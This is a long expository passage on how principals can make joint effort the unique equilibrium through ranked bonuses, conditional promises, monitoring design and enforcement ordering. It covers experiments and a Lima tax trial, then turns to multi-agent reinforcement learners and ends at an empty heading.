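Suppose the principal of the two-task project promises each agent a bonus of 2 if the project succeeds and the other agent worked, and a bonus of 4 if it succeeds even though the other agent shirked. Each agent then gets 1 from either working or shirking, whatever the other does. If the principal raises both bonuses slightly, working becomes strictly better in both cases. Both agents therefore work, so neither collects the higher bonus, and the principal pays just over 4 in total, where 4 is the cost of partial implementation.

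The example is a little artificial, because a principal who can verify that an agent's colleague worked can probably verify that the agent itself worked, and she could then pay each of them 1 for working. Conditional payments are more useful when the principal sees who acts but the cost of acting depends on who else acts. In the joint venture, where joining costs an agent 2 if it joins alone and 1 if both join, she can promise 2 to an agent that joins alone and 1 to each if both join. Joining is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, and she pays 2 in total instead of the 3 she would pay under a ranking scheme.

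Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) turn this idea into a general theorem in *K-Implementation*, first published in 2004. They consider an outsider who wants to influence a game but cannot change its rules, forbid any action or charge the players. The outsider can only promise payments that depend on what all the players do. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that a player avoids any dominated action, meaning one for which some other action is never worse and sometimes better.

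In their introductory example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one if it is the only user there, and half as much if both choose the same provider. The game has two equilibria in which the users choose different providers, and each user prefers the one that gives it the fast provider. The outsider promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, user 1 now does better with the fast provider and user 2 with the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

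The theorem gives the price of making any chosen combination of actions z the only one that survives when players avoid dominated actions. In a finite game where every player has at least two actions, the price is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff before any promise, zᵢ is its intended action, z₋ᵢ is what the others are meant to do, and xᵢ is any action open to player i. Each term is the most that a player could gain by departing from the plan while everyone else follows it.

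To prove this, Monderer and Tennenholtz let the outsider pay a player only for taking its intended action. For each combination of actions the others might take, the payment must at least cover what the player could have gained by acting differently. These payments may be large when the others depart from the plan, but if everyone follows it, the outsider pays only the amounts in the formula. Dominance also requires the intended action to be strictly better in at least one case, and the outsider can ensure this for free by slightly raising a payment it will not have to make.

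If z is already a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, so every term is zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz conclude that a combination of actions can be implemented at zero cost exactly when it is an equilibrium. The same sum is the least that a principal who observes actions must pay for partial implementation, which only requires z to be an equilibrium. Making z the only equilibrium therefore costs nothing extra if payments can depend on everyone's actions.

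The result becomes harder to use in other settings. If the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If the players have private information, implementation at zero cost is not always possible. If the plan requires players to choose at random, the outsider usually sees only their choices, not the odds they used. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention one exception, a system administrator who can read the programs that users submit.

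### A parallel result from control theory

Researchers in Moscow reached a similar result by another route. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) compares Western contract theory with a tradition that Vladimir Burkov founded at the Institute of Control Sciences in 1969. In 2000, Novikov and Tsvetkov published a theorem about agents whose costs depend on one another's actions. The principal assigns each agent an action. If the agent takes it, the principal reimburses the agent's cost, calculated from what the others actually did, and adds a small bonus δᵢ. Otherwise, the principal pays the agent nothing.

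An agent then earns δᵢ by following the plan, whatever the others do, and at most zero by departing from it. The plan is therefore the only equilibrium, and the principal pays the sum of the agents' costs under the plan plus the small bonuses. Novikov calls this the decomposition of the agents' game, because each agent can decide as if it were alone. The payments of 1 and 2 in the joint venture are an example.

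The theorem's scheme does not need to treat identical agents unequally, but the principal must observe every agent's action and be able to base each agent's pay on all of them. If an agent's pay depends only on its own action, the same theory guarantees only that the plan is a Nash equilibrium, and ruling out other equilibria requires further conditions on the agents' costs. Novikov argues that Winter and Segal find that uniqueness requires discrimination because their principals can use less information.

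The theory also covers a principal who observes only the joint result. If she promises to cover each agent's cost when the result is reached and to pay nothing otherwise, there is usually a second equilibrium in which nobody does anything. Bengt Holmström's penalty for a whole team that misses its target has the same weakness.

Conditional promises can create a motive to collude. In the example with two service providers, the users get a total of 10 if they choose different providers. If both choose the fast provider, they get 6 plus the promised 10, so user 1 could pay user 2 to join it there. Promising user 1 slightly more than 1 and user 2 slightly more than 4 is enough and avoids this problem. Under the Novikov–Tsvetkov scheme, agents who can make side payments cannot gain by departing from the plan together. Novikov reports that Goubko proved this for coalitions of any size.

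### Promises that should never fall due

The agents have to believe that the principal would make the promised payments, even though she expects never to owe them. If A suspects that she would refuse to pay 2 to a lone joiner, staying out is again reasonable for A when B might stay out too. Experience does little to help, because the agents never see her pay as long as the scheme works. She could deposit the money with a third party, but she would need to have it in advance.

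The promised bonuses can be large. In a project with ten tasks, an agent needs a bonus of 2 if all nine colleagues work, 4 if eight do, and so on up to 1,024 if none do. The principal expects to pay 20 in total. But if everyone shirked and the project succeeded by luck, she would owe 10,240, so agents who doubt that she has this much have reason not to trust the promise.

Promising 2 to a lone joiner also makes mistakes more expensive for the principal. If the other agent stays out by accident, she pays 2 and gets no venture, whereas she would have paid only 1 under the contract that merely makes joining an equilibrium.

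Heijmans (2022), in *The Global Climate Game*, proposes a related policy, "network subsidies", for efforts to slow climate change that work better when more countries or firms join in. These subsidies correct for the whole effect participants have on one another, but cost the policymaker nothing in equilibrium.

### Two public messages

Conditional payments require the principal to observe actions. Yuan returns to Winter's problem, where the principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and adds a stage before work begins in which each agent publicly chooses one of two messages, "collaborate" or "monopolize". The two choices determine the bonuses for success. The principal pays no more than the cost of partial implementation, the agents get equal bonuses, and nothing is secret.

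Invented numbers for the two-task project show how a mechanism of this kind can work.

| Messages | A's bonus | B's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Both collaborate** | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| **Only A monopolizes** | 4.06 | 0 |
| **Only B monopolizes** | 0 | 4.06 |
| **Both monopolize** | 0 | 0 |

If A monopolizes and B collaborates, B has no reason to work, so A works alone, the project succeeds half the time, and A nets 1.03. If A instead collaborates and then shirks, and B also collaborates, A gets 1.02 when B works and 0.51 when B shirks, both less than the 1.03 from monopolizing. If B monopolizes, A gets nothing whether it monopolizes or collaborates and then shirks. Collaborating and then shirking is therefore never better for A than monopolizing and sometimes worse, so A should not do it.

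When A collaborates, B can infer that A intends to work, since A would otherwise have monopolized. A can infer the same about B. If both collaborate and work, each nets 1.04, more than either could get by monopolizing. The principal pays 4.08 and can bring this as close to 4 as she likes by reducing the margins.

In the last row of the table, it is still a Nash equilibrium for both agents to monopolize and then shirk. They get nothing, but neither can gain by switching to "collaborate" alone, because its bonus would still be zero. The reasoning above excludes this equilibrium only by deleting weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Ranking schemes with slightly raised payments require deleting only strategies that are worse than some alternative in every remaining case.

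Weak dominance requires stronger assumptions about the agents. An agent who is certain that its colleague will monopolize loses nothing by monopolizing too. To rule this out, we must assume that the agent gives some weight to the possibility that its colleague will collaborate, however unlikely. But the argument also assumes that each agent is sure its colleague will not collaborate and then shirk. The agents must therefore consider some unlikely possibilities while dismissing others completely. They must also treat a message as evidence of a plan. An agent who thinks its colleague chose "collaborate" by mistake, or without thinking ahead, has no reason to expect that colleague to work.

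The result of repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies can also depend on the order of deletion. Yuan's February 2026 draft addresses this problem with a mechanism in which full effort is the only outcome under any order, but agents still have more to work out than under a public ranking scheme. The mechanism is therefore attractive if the agents reason carefully and the principal cannot pay them unequally or keep secrets. It gives less protection against an agent that simply expects the worst.

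A principal can also learn what agents know from the choices they make before the work begins. *Pay to Quit* (Park and Sohn, 2026) studies experts who privately know whether their parts of a project need costly repairs, while the principal sees only whether they take part. If she rewards only participation, she does not learn this information and her cost of coordination stays high. She can lower the cost of unique implementation by offering a higher success bonus to experts who opt out than to those who take part.

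### When nobody is sure of the payoffs

Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, uses ordinary public payments and changes what the agents know about the game. Acting brings each agent an additional benefit x, which may be negative. Before anyone knows x, a planner announces a subsidy for each agent that acts. Each agent then estimates x with a small private error and decides whether to act. This is a global game, a type of model that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993.

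The planner chooses a threshold x* and wants every agent to act when its estimate of x is above x*. Heijmans proves that, if the errors are small enough, exactly one set of subsidies makes this the only equilibrium. Agent i's subsidy is

sᵢ = cᵢ − x* − [wᵢ(0) + wᵢ(1) + … + wᵢ(N − 1)]/N,

where cᵢ is its payoff from not acting and wᵢ(n) is the part of its payoff from acting that depends on how many others, n, act.

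The average in this formula comes from what an agent believes when its own estimate is exactly x*. Each of the others acts if its estimate is higher. Because the errors are small and private, the agent thinks its own estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the N estimates. It therefore considers every number of others acting, from 0 to N − 1, equally likely.

In the joint venture, a threshold of zero gives each agent a subsidy of 1.5. Neither would join alone for that amount if x were known to be zero.

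### Testing the formula on the two-task project

Heijmans also applies his method to Winter's problem of hidden effort, with x as an added cost of shirking. An agent's bonus is its cost of effort minus the threshold x*, all divided by the average amount that effort adds to the chance of success. In the two-task project that average is 3/8, so with a threshold of zero the bonus is 1/(3/8) = 8/3, the same as under private contracts.

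Heijmans also remarks, incorrectly, that this bonus equals the average of the bonuses an agent would need at each rank. The bonuses at the two ranks are 4 and 2, which average 3. In a team of ten, paying the average of the ranked bonuses would cost about 205 per agent, while Heijmans's formula gives about 10.

A public bonus of 8/3 does not rule out joint shirking when everyone knows the payoffs, so the uncertainty must be what rules it out. An agent that works alone gains 2/3 in expected pay but loses 1 from the effort, which leaves it 1/3 worse off. If it estimates that shirking would bring an additional loss of more than 1/3, it works whatever its colleague does. An agent with an estimate just below 1/3 thinks there is about an even chance that its colleague's estimate is above 1/3, and this is enough to make it work too. The same reasoning then applies to lower and lower estimates, down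 to zero. An agent with an estimate below −1/3 shirks whatever its colleague does, and similar reasoning from there shows that agents shirk at every estimate below zero.

The rare cases in which shirking is very costly have the same effect as the rare bonus of 4 in the private lottery. The principal does not have to pay for these cases, but she cannot create them either. If everybody knows that x is 0.1, joint shirking is still an equilibrium at a bonus of 8/3. The offers must also be public, because each agent has to know what its colleague will do at each estimate.

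The bonus of 8/3 also does not guarantee effort in every case. If shirking turns out to be slightly pleasant (x below zero), both agents shirk. To get them to work even when x is as low as −0.2, the principal has to offer each of them a bonus of 1.2/(3/8) = 3.2.

A subsidy can be too high for a planner who cares about the agents' welfare. In the joint venture, joining together costs each agent 1, so it benefits them only if x is above 1. A subsidy of 0.5 each makes them join in exactly those cases. With a subsidy of 1.5, they also join when x is between 0 and 1, even though the venture then costs more than it is worth to them. Heijmans therefore recommends moderation when the planner must choose a policy before learning which outcome is best. A principal with her own reasons for wanting the venture may still prefer the larger subsidy.

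### Does uncertainty remove the case for unequal pay?

Heijmans concludes that even a little uncertainty can overturn the finding that the best contracts discriminate. This conclusion depends on his requirement that all agents start to act at the same threshold. He also considers a planner who sets different thresholds for different groups. When an agent in the group with the lowest threshold has an estimate exactly at that threshold, it knows that nobody in the other groups will act. Only members of its own group might also act, so it needs a higher subsidy. Agents in a group with a higher threshold can count on every group with a lower threshold to act.

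If the two agents in the joint venture have very slightly different thresholds, this calculation gives subsidies of almost exactly 2 and 1, the same payments as in the ranking scheme. A planner who only wants both agents to join whenever x is above zero can therefore pay them equally or unequally for the same total of 3.

When agents differ, the ranking scheme can be cheaper. For the three firms adopting a technical standard, each with a cost of 20, it cost 46. Heijmans's equal-threshold formula for agents that care who else acts deducts half of what each firm gains from the other two. Firms A, B and C gain 3, 4 and 11, so the subsidies are 18.5, 18 and 14.5, a total of 51. The ranking scheme costs less because it deducts the larger of the two benefits in each pair of firms rather than their average.

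When effort is hidden, equal treatment costs less, with a total of 5.33 in the two-task project instead of 6. The case for the formula is therefore strongest when the agents are alike, the principal sees only the joint result, and there is real doubt about the payoffs.

### Choosing what to monitor

A principal can also reduce the extra cost by measuring performance in smaller units. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024) let the principal divide the agents into monitoring teams and observe a signal of each team's joint performance. They find that she always uses all her monitoring capacity if she wants a unique outcome, but does not always do so under partial implementation.

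The ten-task project shows why. Suppose she can see whether each monitoring team has completed all its tasks, and pays public bonuses for that instead of for the success of the whole project. Winter's formula gives the totals.

| Monitoring teams | Joint work is an equilibrium | Joint work is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One team of ten | 20 | 2,046 |
| Teams of nine and one | 20 | 1,024 |
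| Teams of six and four | 20 | 156 |
| Two teams of five | 20 | 124 |
| Five teams of two | 20 | 30 |
| Ten teams of one | 20 | 20 |

Finer monitoring saves nothing for a principal who trusts her agents to coordinate, because an agent that expects all its colleagues to work doubles the chance of success by working, whether its team has two members or ten. But an agent that fears the others will shirk has much less to fear in a small team. The table also illustrates the article's finding that teams of equal size are best. A principal who can monitor only two teams pays least when each has five agents.

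Halac and colleagues also find that the principal should mix agents with high and low costs of effort within each team. Suppose she has four agents, two with a cost of 1 and two with a cost of 2, and can monitor two pairs. In each pair, the first agent's bonus is four times its cost and the second's is twice its cost. Pairing agents with equal costs requires total bonuses of 6 + 12 = 18. Mixed pairs require 8 each, or 16 in total, because a low-cost agent can go first in both. Both agents in a mixed pair get a bonus of 4, so the high-cost agent keeps less after subtracting its cost of effort. When the principal is limited in how she can allocate agents, Halac and colleagues find that she tends to monitor those with higher costs more closely.

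### When agents provide the monitoring

Monitoring is harder if the principal cannot judge the work herself. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, agents investigate related questions, and what one agent learns helps the principal check the others. Her signals are only as good as the effort agents put into producing them, whereas Cusumano, Gan and Pieroth, among others, give the principal a rich set of signals on which to base pay.

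Suppose each question has answer A or B, neighbouring questions have the same answer three quarters of the time, and finding an answer costs 1. If an agent's neighbour works, the agent matches the neighbour's answer with probability 3/4 by working and 1/2 by guessing. A payment of 4 for a match is therefore just enough to make the agent work, and costs the principal 3 on average.

The principal can spend less by paying 4 only if the agent matches both its neighbours. If everyone works, the agent does so with probability 9/16. If it guesses instead, the probability falls to 5/16. Working therefore still raises the agent's expected pay by 1, but the principal now pays only 2.25 on average. However, the neighbours' pay depends on the agent in the same way, so if they all report "A" without investigating, they all match and each is paid 4.

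The robust contract avoids this circle by using reports in only one direction. The principal checks the agent whose question is closest to her own expertise, uses that agent's report to check the next, and continues down the chain. Each agent can then count on its monitor to work. In the example, an agent in the middle of the chain costs 3 instead of 2.25.

The guarantee also affects which questions the team studies. Agents are cheaper to motivate when their questions are close to their monitors', so the principal chooses questions nearer to her own expertise than she would if she cared only about what the team could learn. Confidential assignments can largely remove this distortion. She usually gives agents the questions she most wants answered, but occasionally assigns two of them closely related questions and promises a large bonus for matching answers. Each agent sees only its own question,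 so it cannot rule out that a colleague can check its answer. As she makes these paired assignments rarer and their bonuses larger, the expected cost approaches the minimum.

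## Tests of unequal rewards on people

Winter's unequal bonuses guarantee joint work only if agents care mainly about their own pay and can work out what their colleagues will do. Both assumptions are doubtful for people. Someone who learns that an identical colleague earns more may shirk out of resentment, and a colleague who expects this may shirk too.

Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested the theory on 105 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. Participants were in groups of three, and each chose whether to work at a cost of 90 Taler, an experimental currency (90 Taler were worth just over one euro). Members earned a fixed reward for every unit their group produced. Output followed one of two schedules and involved no luck, so attitudes to risk could not affect the results.

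| Members working | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Units produced, complements** | 20 | 40 | 65 | 100 |
| **Units produced, substitutes** | 20 | 55 | 80 | 100 |

With complements, the first member to work adds 20 units, the second 25 and the third 35. They therefore need rewards of at least 4.5, 3.6 and about 2.6 Taler per unit. Rewards of 5, 4 and 3 exceed these amounts and make joint work the only equilibrium. Rewards of 4 each cost the same in total but leave a second equilibrium in which all three shirk. With substitutes, under rewards of 5, 4 and 3, the member who gets 3 should shirk while the other two work.

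Everyone knew all three rewards, and each group played six rounds with the same members and rewards.

| Treatment | Decisions to work | Groups with full effort in every round |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements, unequal rewards** | 91.7% | 6 of 12 |
| **Complements, equal rewards** | 72.2% | 3 of 11 |
| **Substitutes, unequal rewards** | 65.3% | 0 of 12 |

Unequal rewards produced more effort than equal ones for the same money, as the theory predicts, but the evidence for this difference is not strong. With only 23 groups, a gap this large would arise by chance about six or seven times in a hundred if the two schemes worked equally well. In the first round alone, the gap was smaller, 88.9% against 78.9%, and could easily have arisen by chance.

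Under equal rewards of 4 Taler per unit, working was the better choice for anyone who thought each colleague would work with a probability of at least 22%. Joint work was also the risk-dominant equilibrium, yet people shirked in more than a quarter of their decisions. A principal who pays only enough to make joint work risk-dominant therefore runs a real risk that people will shirk. Under unequal rewards, 83% of members expected both colleagues to work, compared with 62% under equal rewards.

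### Did the low-paid members resent it?

The member on 3 Taler earned less than two identical colleagues under both technologies, but worked 88.9% of the time with complements and 22.2% with substitutes. If the other two worked, working earned this member an extra 105 Taler with complements and 60 with substitutes, and cost 90. Resentment alone cannot explain the low effort with substitutes, because the rewards were just as unequal with complements.

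Goerg and colleagues did not test equal rewards of 4 Taler with substitutes, so the low effort with substitutes is not evidence that equal rewards would have done better, either. The theory predicts one shirker there too, because the third member would have gained only 80 from working.

With complements, the low-paid members worked in 64 of their 72 decisions (88.9%). In five of the eight cases where they shirked, shirking was more profitable given what they expected of their colleagues. The best-paid members worked slightly more often (97.2%), so the low-paid members may have felt some resentment.

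A slightly stronger dislike of earning less than others could have led the best-paid member to undo the scheme. If everybody shirks, this member gets 100 Taler. By working alone, the member would get 110, but the colleagues would get 160 and 120. The member would gain 10 Taler but fall behind the other two by a total of 60. If the member minds each Taler of that shortfall at least a sixth as much as losing a Taler, the member would be no better off working alone, and joint shirking would be an equilibrium again.

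Better-paid members initially expected more resentment than there was. In the first round, they predicted that the low-paid colleague would shirk in 42% of their predictions, but only 3 of the 12 low-paid members (25%) did. In the later rounds, low-paid members shirked in 5 of 60 decisions.

These conditions favoured unequal pay. The experimenters assigned the rewards at random, so the low-paid members had no employer to blame. They had to tolerate the unequal rewards for only about 70 minutes, and average earnings were about seven euros. An employee who has worked beside a better-paid colleague for years may react differently.

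### When a raise reduces effort

If agents work one after another, higher rewards can reduce effort even when nobody cares about fairness. Klor, Kube and colleagues call this incentive reversal in *Can higher rewards lead to less effort?* (2014). It can also occur in the project with two tasks.

Suppose A moves first and has a bonus of 1.5, while B sees what A does and has a bonus of 2.1. B works only if A has worked. A gets 0.5 if both work and an average of 0.375 if both shirk, so both work.

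Now suppose the principal raises A's bonus to 1.9 and B's to 4.1. B now works whatever A does. A gets 0.9 by working and 0.95 on average by shirking, so A shirks, and the chance of success falls from 1 to 1/2 even though both bonuses are higher. Keeping the original bonuses but halving B's cost of effort would have the same effect. In both cases B's effort no longer depends on A's, so A has less to lose by shirking.

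*Can higher bonuses lead to less effort?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports two experiments that support the prediction. A bonus large enough to make an agent work regardless of what others do is therefore useful when agents decide simultaneously, but can be harmful when an earlier agent works only to keep a later one working.

Steeply unequal pay also did poorly in a different kind of sequential team. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2021), in *Equal and unequal profit sharing in highly interdependent work groups*, gave people a three-stage production process in which each stage was harder than the last and needed its output. They compared equal profit shares with shares that rose steeply from stage to stage. The sharing rule had no overall effect on profits, but profits grew more over time under equal sharing. Assigning people to stages by merit rather than at random raised profits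 significantly.

This is evidence against pay that rises steeply along a chain of production, but not against Winter's sequential contracts. Those contracts also pay later workers more, but they give every worker enough to make effort worthwhile. Shares that rise for some other reason can leave the first worker with too little, so that later workers have nothing to build on.

### Sellers who chose their own offers

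In *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities* (2009), Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier tested exclusive contracts in an experiment where the principal was also a participant. They recreated a market in which a seller keeps out a competitor by signing up enough of the buyers.

When sellers had to offer all buyers the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other first made exclusion less likely, even though their promises were not binding. Sellers responded with more generous offers. This supports Kambhampati's argument that agents who can talk are unlikely to settle on an equilibrium that is bad for all of them.

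But when buyers could talk, exclusion was more likely if sellers could make unequal offers than if offers had to be equal. Sellers also made divide-and-conquer offers more often when buyers could talk. One would expect this from a seller who understands the problem, because buyers who talk can persuade each other to refuse when each would lose by signing alone. Talking helps much less against an offer that fully compensates one buyer, who then has no reason to keep a promise to refuse.

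In the 2007 working paper, Landeo and Spier also report that secret offers made it harder for sellers to exclude the competitor profitably. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's later theory predicts a similar effect for a principal who has not committed to a known lottery.

### Threatening taxpayers in order

A tax office that cannot pursue everyone who owes money faces a similar problem, with threats in place of rewards. Suppose ten people each owe 100, and anyone who settles voluntarily pays 50. The office can collect by force from only two people, whom it picks at random from those who haven't settled. If everyone else settles, a person who holds out is certain to lose 100, so they should settle too. But if nobody settles, each person has a one in five chance of losing 100, an average loss of only 20, so nobody has a reason to settle.

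The office can remove the second equilibrium by announcing an order in which it will pursue people who don't settle. The first two settle because they would otherwise lose 100 for certain. The next two can infer this, so they know they are now at the front of the queue and settle too, and so on down the list. Everybody pays the same 50, and the office does not have to use force.

This requires taxpayers far down the list to follow many steps of reasoning, and laboratory experiments suggest that people rarely manage more than two or three. In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) therefore designed a version in which the tax office threatens a small batch of people at a time, with a deadline. When someone pays, the office moves the threat to the next person. The researchers tested it in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, on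 13,432 people who had missed a payment in 2021. Each month, the district could order only about 400 garnishments, which are seizures of money from bank accounts.

If q is the probability that a taxpayer will not pay and D is the debt, the ranking score was

(1 − q) × D / q.

The numerator is the money a threat is expected to bring in, and the denominator is the probability that the office has to carry out the threat and use up a garnishment. Someone who owes 1,000 and fails to pay with probability 0.2 scores 4,000, so they rank ahead of someone who owes 2,000 and fails to pay with probability 0.5, who scores 2,000. The researchers estimated these probabilities from earlier tax records.

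They assigned half the taxpayers to the new method and half to the usual one. Under the usual method, the district notified everyone at once, sent formal legal writs to most of them, and garnished some accounts months later. Under the new method, the district gave the 400 people with the highest scores a deadline, which was six weeks away on average. It told the next 400 that garnishment would follow within 12 weeks and that they might move up to the first group at any time. It gave the rest no date. The district updated the groups every week.

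Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more tax under the new method. An estimate less sensitive to a few very large debts puts the gain at 7.5%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 10.5%. The district garnished almost the same number of accounts under both methods, 533 and 531, but sent about a third as many writs under the new one.

The groups' separate responses are more informative about the theory than the total. Being in the first group raised the chance of paying in any given week by about 3.6 percentage points. Being in the second group had little or no effect, and people in the third group became slightly less likely to pay, perhaps because they realised they were a low priority. People thus responded to an immediate threat, but there is little sign that those further down the list reasoned that their turn would come. The method worked because the office kept moving a credible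 threat to new people, not because of such reasoning.

In theory, the office should threaten no more people than it can pursue and should set short deadlines. But some people respond slowly, so a short deadline can waste garnishments on those who would have paid a little later. The district took about nine weeks on average to carry out its threats. Kapon and colleagues estimate that strict six-week deadlines with roughly the same number of garnishments would have raised revenue by only 1.8%, which is not clearly different from zero.

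Jesús María later adopted a simpler version that ranks people by debt alone and issues two rounds of 500 threats. This version has an estimated gain of 11.3% but needs about 640 garnishments.

The experiment may understate the benefit of the new method, because the method took less staff time and employees used the time they saved to help with the usual one. But the district normally collects most of its taxes in the end, so it was probably not stuck in an equilibrium where hardly anyone pays. The gain supports the claim that a tax office can use its limited capacity more effectively, but it is weaker evidence that an ordering can rescue a system from widespread refusal to pay. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022) ran a more controlled test in a companion laboratory study, and Kapon and colleagues report that the basic design performed well there.

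### The extra cost remains unmeasured

None of these studies directly measured the extra cost of making the intended outcome the only equilibrium. In the Bonn experiment with complements, the cheapest rewards that would make joint work an equilibrium total about 7.7 Taler per unit, and the cheapest that would make it the only equilibrium total about 10.7. Equal rewards would have to total 13.5 to make it the only equilibrium. Measuring the extra cost would require comparing the budgets needed for the same effort, but Goerg and colleagues paid 12 under both schemes and compared the effort that a fixed budget could buy.

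A direct test would reduce both sets of rewards until effort collapsed. The difference might be smaller than the theoretical 3 Taler. Even equal rewards totalling 12 Taler failed more than a quarter of the time, so a principal who relied on people to coordinate would probably have to pay well over 7.7 Taler to get reliable effort.

The sellers in Landeo and Spier's experiment set their own prices, so it comes closer to measuring the extra cost of guaranteeing the intended outcome. But a seller may prefer a cheap offer that sometimes fails over an expensive one that always works, so the offers don't show what a guarantee would cost. In the tax example, the extra cost is zero by design, because the threat never has to be carried out if everyone obeys.

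## From payments to training rewards: agents that learn

The participants in the Bonn experiment could read the whole reward scheme and think about what their colleagues would do. Many AI agents instead develop their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually takes the better-rewarded actions more often. When several agents learn together, each agent's best action changes as the others learn, so a principal who sets their rewards needs to know which behaviour they will settle on.

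A unique equilibrium does not guarantee that learning agents will reach it. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, but many simple learners circle around it without ever settling. Convergence is easier to guarantee in games with strategic complements. Such a game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and every action that survives the repeated deletion of dominated actions lies between them. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves that the play of a wide class of learners, including agents that respond to what the others did last and agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, also ends up between these two equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, the lowest and the highest coincide, so the game is dominance-solvable and all these learners converge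 to its solution.

In the two-task project, suppose the principal offers A a bonus of 4.1 and B a bonus of 2.1. A earns more by working whatever B does, so A learns to work. Once A works, B also earns more by working, so B learns to work too. Neither agent has to understand the contract or reason about the other. The private lottery of numbered bonuses works the same way if agents learn separately what to do with each number. An agent with number 50 no longer has to follow 49 steps of reasoning, but it earns more by working only after agents with number 49 have learned to work, so a long chain takes a long time to learn.

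Learners also need a larger margin than agents who reason, because most learning algorithms keep trying other actions from time to time. If A still shirks in 10% of projects to explore, B needs a bonus of at least 4/1.9, or about 2.105, so 2.1 is no longer enough.

### What lower bonuses leave to chance

With a bonus of b, an agent in the two-task project gains from working only if its colleague works with a probability above 4/b − 1. At a bonus of 2.2, this threshold is 0.82, so joint work is an equilibrium. However, an agent will learn to work only if it is already fairly sure that its colleague will work.

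The last column of the table shows how often both agents end up working in a simple model of learning. Each agent starts with a probability of working, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and adjusts it in proportion to what it would gain by working more. Both end up working if their starting probabilities add up to more than twice the threshold, and both end up shirking if the sum is less.

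| Bonus for each agent | Total | Threshold | Starting points that lead to joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.82 | 7% |
| 8/3 | 5.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 78% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 0.14 | 96% |
| just above 4 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Two bonuses of 3 cost the same as the ranking scheme's bonuses of 4 and 2, but they fail from 22% of starting points. The ranking scheme, with its bonuses raised slightly, succeeds from all of them.

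*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a class of games in which agents that each improve their own policy step by step converge to a Nash equilibrium. One sufficient condition is that all agents receive a common reward plus a term that depends only on their own action. A project with equal bonuses meets this condition, because the bonus is common and each agent's cost of effort depends only on its own action. Learning in this project therefore converges to an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be joint shirking.

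The principal can influence the outcome with smaller bonuses if she controls the agents' initial behaviour. Two agents that start by working half the time learn to work if the bonus is above 8/3. In a project with ten tasks, agents that start this way need a bonus of about 26.6 each. If they already work 90% of the time, perhaps because they first learned to imitate agents that worked, about 3.2 each is enough. The total is then about 32, compared with 2,046 for public bonuses that guarantee joint work from any starting point. Someone who trains agents can often choose their initial behaviour, whereas an employer can rarely choose what new employees expect of one another.

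### Learners without regret

Computer scientists often assume less about how agents learn. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by taking the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero as play continues. The average play of such learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no agent would gain on average by switching to a single fixed action. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) attributes this standard convergence result to work by Foster and Vohra and by Hart and Mas-Colell around 2000.

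If each agent can only work or shirk, no-regret learners also reach the single equilibrium of a ranking scheme. With a bonus of 4.1, A earns at least 0.025 more by working than by shirking, whatever B does. Every project in which A shirks adds to its regret, so A must shirk less and less often. Once A nearly always works, B also earns more by working, so B must shirk less and less often too.

How fast this happens depends on the margins. If each agent's average regret is 0.001, bonuses of 4.1 and 2.1 guarantee only that A shirks in at most 4% of projects and B in at most 44%. B's limit is higher because its margin is small and A's occasional shirking can make shirking profitable for B. Bonuses of 5 and 2.5 lower the limits to 0.4% and 1.4%, but raise the total bonus from 6.2 to 7.5. A principal with limited time for training therefore has reason to pay more than the slight raise that is enough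 in theory.

With more than two actions, a unique equilibrium no longer guarantees anything about no-regret learners, even when actions are complements. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Agent A can do a cheap task at a cost of 0.75, an expensive one at 8.5, or both. Agent B can do a small task at 0.25. The project earns 10 if they do all three tasks and 1 if they do only the cheap and small ones. A receives 92.5% of the earnings, and B receives one eighteenth.

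When B works, A does best by doing only the cheap task, which earns it 0.175, while doing both earns it nothing after costs. But B's effort then adds only 1 to the project's income, and B's share of that gain doesn't cover the cost of its effort. B stops, and A has no reason to continue alone. The only Nash equilibrium is for neither to work, which is also the only outcome left after deleting dominated actions.

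Suppose the agents do all three tasks in 80% of rounds and nothing in the others. A breaks even. It could have earned more by doing only the cheap task in the busy rounds, but regret is measured against taking the same action in every round, and doing the cheap task every time would have lost it 0.01 on average. B has no regret either, so this pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This one is good for the principal, but the no-regret condition also permits departures that harm her. She can avoid them by making the intended action better than every alternative in every round, which is more than uniqueness requires.

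### Why reward shaping cannot remove an equilibrium

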